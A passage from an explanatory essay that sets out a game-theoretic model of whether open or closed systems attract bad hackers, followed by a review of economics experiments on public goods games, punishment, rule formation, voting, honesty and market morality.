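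Suppose there are two systems, A and B, and two equally skilled hackers, each of whom has a 20% chance of being bad. Each picks one system to search and is certain to find a flaw there, but if both pick the same system, each has a 50% chance of being first. A flaw is worth 10 to a good hacker and 100 to a bad one, and searching a closed system costs 20. If A is open and B is closed, good hackers always choose A, because searching B costs more than a flaw is worth to them. Bad hackers choose B, where they expect little competition. The table shows the chance that a bad hacker is the first to find a flaw in each system.

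| | System A | System B | Expected number of systems exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A open, B closed | 0% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Both closed | 19% | 19% | 0.38 |
| Both open | 15% | 15% | 0.30 |

Keeping system B secret excludes people who would have helped its owner. The owner of either system does better by opening it, whatever the other owner does, but part of the benefit comes from sending bad hackers to the other system. When A opens while B stays closed, A's risk falls from 19% to 0 and B's rises from 19% to 36%.

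Obscurity can still work in this small example if overcoming it costs enough. If examining B cost 80, a bad hacker would gain at most 20 there and at least 50 from A, so nobody would examine B. Park and Park rule this out for two hackers by assuming that a flaw is worth at least twice as much to a bad hacker as the search costs. In their larger models, open systems become crowded and a few hackers stand to gain enormously, so someone will eventually examine a closed system despite the cost. They prove that if there are enough hackers, and very large rewards are more common among the bad ones, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaws in any closed system than in any open one.

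The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park think this is realistic because people often find flaws by accident. Their model assumes that good and bad hackers face the same costs, but legal threats probably deter good hackers more, which would make closed systems even less safe than the model implies.

A more serious limitation is that the model stops when someone finds the flaw, and counts a system as safer if that person reports it. Park and Park expect AI to bring in more hackers, and say good hackers may become less motivated if nobody fixes what they report. They argue that this would strengthen their result, since even fewer good hackers would choose to examine closed systems. But it would also weaken the case for calling open systems secure. If a report sits in a queue for 13 weeks and a bad hacker finds the same flaw in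 the tenth, the good hacker's earlier discovery does little to protect users.

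## What do people do when they can exploit the rules or change them?

Interviews with hackers show that some people report flaws they could have sold, but they don't show how common such people are. Economists have studied similar choices in the laboratory, where everyone faces the same temptation and plays for real money. In the simplest experiments, participants can only cooperate or exploit other people's cooperation. In others, they can also change the rules, which makes them more like someone who can repair a flaw.

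### Twenty tokens each

In a standard public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens. They can keep the tokens or put some into a shared project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four players. A player who contributes one token therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

| | Her earnings | Each other player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | 32 |
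| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone but her contributes 20 | 44 | 24 |
| Only she contributes 20 | 8 | 28 |

A player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so this is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a review of 12 such experiments. Average contributions in the early rounds were between 40% and 60% of the tokens, but in the final round 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

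To investigate what causes this pattern, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (*Are people conditionally cooperative?*, 2001) had 44 students in Zurich play the game once. Each student filled in a table saying how much she would contribute if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen player's table determined what she actually contributed, so everyone had a reason to fill it in honestly.

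Half the students were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more when the others gave more. Another 30% gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. About 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the others, and only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly.

One free rider can be enough to make cooperation collapse in a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose he gives nothing and plays repeatedly with three cooperators, who each give the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. If the cooperators start at 10, each sees contributions of 10, 10 and 0, and gives 6.7 in the next round. Their contributions shrink by a third every round, and by the tenth round they each give less than 0.3, although none of them set out to exploit anyone.

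If the members of the refund scheme learned of the fault and the managers did not fix it, the conditional cooperators might start drawing money too.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter also let players punish one another. Their 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then pay to reduce someone's earnings. A 10% cut cost the punisher 1 token, a 20% cut cost 2, and larger cuts cost progressively more. Some students stayed in the same group throughout. Others changed groups at random every round, so they had almost no chance of benefiting if a punished player later behaved better. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

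| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

A selfish player would never pay to punish someone she won't meet again, so in a group of selfish players no one would have reason to fear punishment. But the students did punish, and the further someone's contribution fell below the group's average, the more heavily they punished her. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average typically lost about two-thirds of her earnings for the round.

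People can't punish a finder they can't identify, and even when they know who is cheating, punishment may matter less outside the laboratory. Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but finds little evidence in ethnography or the history of shared resources that communities depend on it. In his view, the institutions people develop for themselves typically keep the burden of imposing sanctions low and ensure that people will have to deal with one another again.

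### Moving to a group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose their rules by moving between two communities. Their 84 participants played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members couldn't. A punisher paid 1 token to take 3 from someone else.

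In the first round, only 37% chose the community with sanctions. Its members contributed more than the others but earned less, because they lost so much to punishment. By the final round, 93% had chosen it. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and earned 51.4 compared with 41.9.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five of them, most people again ended up in the community with sanctions, where they contributed and earned more. In Oxford and Warsaw, those who chose sanctions didn't earn significantly more than the rest, and only 64% of the Oxford participants chose them in the final round. The early reluctance didn't reappear, since more than half the participants in every city chose sanctions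 in the first round.

People who leave a flawed system protect themselves without repairing it. Those who had been exploiting them are worse off, because they now have only one another to exploit. But people leave only if they know something is wrong and have somewhere better to go, and few can easily leave a country to escape its tax code.

### Binding everyone or nobody

In another experiment, players could prevent only themselves from free riding. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, had groups of four play 20 rounds in Amsterdam. In each round, players first said whether they would join an organisation that committed each member to contributing all 20 of their tokens. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required unanimous support. If it formed, its members shared a cost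 of 2 tokens.

The table shows what players would earn if outsiders contributed nothing and each token paid 0.4 to everyone.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

With three members, the organisation is already worth having, because each of them earns 23.3 instead of 20. But the one outsider earns 44. If all four players were selfish, each would like to be the outsider, and the other three would still form the organisation without her.

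The 44 people who played this version usually refused to form an organisation that left someone out. When three people volunteered, they approved the organisation 23% of the time, compared with 69% when all four did. As a result, 83% of the organisations that formed included everyone. Players contributed an average of 10.6 tokens, compared with 5.0 in groups that had no chance to form an organisation. In a version where each token paid 0.65, the averages were 14.1 with that chance and 12.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

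The outsider is like someone who profits from a flaw and has a say in its repair. She would earn 12.5 more as the only outsider than in an organisation of four, so she has a selfish reason to stay out if the others will go ahead without her, but they usually won't. At the approval rates in the experiment, and if nobody contributes when a vote fails, she can expect to earn about 25.5 by staying out and 28 by joining. The volunteers turned down 23.3 because the arrangement was unfair, and this made it unprofitable to exploit them.

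This pressure works much less well in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 308 students. They kept the total return on each token the same across group sizes, so a contribution was worth as much to a large group as a whole as to a small one. Organisations formed 41% of the time in groups of four, 15% in groups of eight and 11% in groups of twelve.

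One reason is that about a fifth of the participants always voted against an organisation that left a few people out. These participants were no more common in larger groups, but one is enough to block a plan. If each volunteer has a 20% chance of being one, the chance of having at least one is 49% with three volunteers, 79% with seven and 91% with eleven. In the experiment, 42%, 77% and 90% of the groups had at least one.

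Outsiders in the larger groups were also less likely to give in. After the volunteers rejected an organisation that left a few people out, only 28% of the outsiders in these groups volunteered in the next round, compared with 45% in groups of four. Detemple and Kosfeld suspect that people feel less social pressure in a larger group. Holding out alone also earns more there. Under their payoffs, a lone outsider would earn 28 in a group of four and 32 in a group of twelve, while she would earn 23 in either group by joining an organisation that included everyone.

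A scheme with 10,000 members could hardly ever repair a flaw if it needed everyone's consent, because anyone profiting from the flaw could veto the repair.

### Rules that people voted for

A majority vote removes that veto, and it may also make a rule more effective. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had students in groups of four play a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, lowering the defector's earnings from 60 to 48. They then played ten more rounds.

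The fine is weak. Cooperating now earns a player only 2 points more than defecting if her partner cooperates, and still earns her 30 points less if her partner defects. She should therefore cooperate only if she is about 94% sure that her partner will.

A group that votes for a fine may contain more cooperative people, who would have behaved well anyway. To account for this, Dal Bó and colleagues had the computer ignore the votes of some randomly chosen groups and decide by chance whether to impose the fine on them. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it. The fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

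*The Democracy Effect* confirms this result with a different statistical method. But it finds no such effect in another experiment, where participants' pay for a task didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore matter mainly where people have to rely on one another. Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that the effect in their experiment wasn't due to players inferring from a vote for the fine that others intended to cooperate.

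If a programmer corrects the refund software, the fault disappears whether or not the members voted for the correction. A vote is more likely to help when the repair depends on people's cooperation, such as a rule that members should return any refund they weren't owed.

### Voting to keep a flaw

Voters may also reject a good repair because they misjudge its effects. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, argue that people underestimate how much a new rule will change behaviour. They therefore prefer policies that would help if everyone carried on as before, even if those policies do harm once people adjust.

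Arden and Brook, the two firms that exploit a gap in the tender rules, could make this mistake. In their prisoner's dilemma, each firm earned 2 million a year when both used the gap and 4 million when both held back. If a reform charged each firm 0.5 million for holding back, to pay for inspections, and 3 million for using the gap, their profits would be as follows, with Arden's first.

| | Brook holds back | Brook uses the gap |
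|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 3.5, 3.5 | −0.5, 3 |
| Arden uses the gap | 3, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

Each firm now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both will hold back and their profits will rise from 2 million to 3.5 million. But a manager who assumes that both firms will keep using the gap expects to lose 1 million, so she will oppose a reform that would benefit her firm.

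Dal Bó and colleagues found in experiments that participants systematically made this kind of mistake, which increased their demand for bad policies.

People may defend a flaw by mistake or because they profit from it. Suppose the refund scheme could deter the finder by checking claims at random for 200 a year, which would cost each member 0.02 and save each 0.09. A member who notices only that the checks never catch anyone may vote to abolish them, but she would probably change her mind if someone explained that they catch nobody because they deter people from exploiting the scheme. The same explanation would give the finder, who stands to gain 600 if the checks end, a stronger reason to vote against them. She could also win over other members by mentioning only the cost. The number of votes for keeping a flaw is therefore a poor guide to how many people profit from it.

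Researchers could study self-interested defence of a rule directly by letting one player profit from the rule and decide whether to repair it. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019), in *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, review a growing number of experiments in which participants influence the rules before they play. But everyone starts in the same position in the games described here, so the closest example of such a player is the outsider who could complete an organisation by joining it.

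Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) asked students to design rules for a public goods game and paid them largely according to how much the players benefited as a group. The students therefore had an incentive to find the rule that was best for everyone, unlike a legislator who votes on matters that affect her own shareholdings. The students also saw how their rules performed and could improve them.

### Honesty when nobody can check

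In most of these games, the researchers can see what everyone does. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) studied a lie that nobody could detect. They had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many units of money, and a 6 paid nothing.

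The average claim would be 2.5 if everyone were honest and 5 if everyone lied as profitably as possible. Some people may find it easier to report whichever of the two rolls pays more, because that number did come up. If everyone did this, the average would be about 3.5.

In every country, the average claim was above 2.5 but well below 5, so people cheated less than they safely could have. Claims tended to be higher in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. Gächter and Schulz suggest that people who grow up surrounded by rule-breaking find dishonesty easier to justify. They measured rule-breaking with data from 2003, when their participants were too young to have had much influence on it. The result is still a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways that could affect both rule-breaking and claims.

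People can be more honest when more money is at stake. For *Civic Honesty around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet held no money, and 51% if it held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate was higher still. The researchers think keeping more money makes people feel more like thieves.

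Someone who exploits a flaw may feel less like a thief than someone who keeps a wallet she was handed. The study's comparison of countries is also less reliable than its comparison of sums of money. When other researchers repeated the study in China, many people kept the wallet safe without emailing the owner, so a missing email doesn't show that someone stole it.

### Markets and shared responsibility

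Someone who finds a flaw and sells it to a broker can tell herself that the broker, or the broker's customer, will do the harm. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech studied whether dealing with other people weakens moral restraint. They offered some participants 10 euros to let the researchers kill a healthy laboratory mouse. Others bargained in a market, where a buyer and a seller could divide 20 euros if they agreed to a deal that killed the mouse. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would have killed without the experiment, so refusing the money saved a mouse's life.

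Of those who decided alone, 46% accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less. So did 72% of sellers who bargained with a single buyer and 76% of sellers in a larger market. Falk and Szech suggest that traders share the guilt, learn from others that trading is acceptable, and get absorbed in the bargaining.

But the traders had several rounds in which to make a deal, while those who decided alone chose once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found that people's moral restraint also weakened when they decided repeatedly on their own, so they attributed the decline to repetition and not to the market. If they are right, someone who finds a flaw and refuses to exploit it once may still give in if she faces the same temptation every month, whether or not she has a buyer.

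A much larger project, *Competition and Moral Behavior* (Christoph Huber and colleagues, 2023), pooled 45 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Different research teams had designed the experiments to test whether competition affects moral behavior. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, but the results varied widely with the experiment's design. That is a reason not to rely heavily on any one experiment, including the one with the mice.

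### Students and small stakes

Most of these experiments used students and paid them modestly. Fischbacher and colleagues' participants earned about $21 on average, and Fehr and Gächter's about $34. These experiments are good at showing whether a rule changes behaviour, because researchers can compare similar people under different rules, but they are less good at showing how many people would exploit a real flaw. Even if Fischbacher and colleagues' 44 participants had been a random sample of all students, the true share of free riders could plausibly have been between 16% and 43%.

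Some evidence links cheating in the laboratory to cheating elsewhere. Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval (2018), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, recruited public transport passengers in Lyon and found that fare-dodgers were more likely to cheat in a dice task. But the amount at stake may change who cheats, since a person who lies for a few euros may still hesitate to take 600 from a fund, and a million may tempt someone who wouldn't bother to lie for so little.

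In the dice task, people can cheat in secret but have nothing to repair. The players in Amsterdam could remove the temptation to free ride, but everyone already knew about it. An experiment closer to the finder's situation would give one player a secret way to take the others' tokens and let her tell them about it at a small loss to herself.
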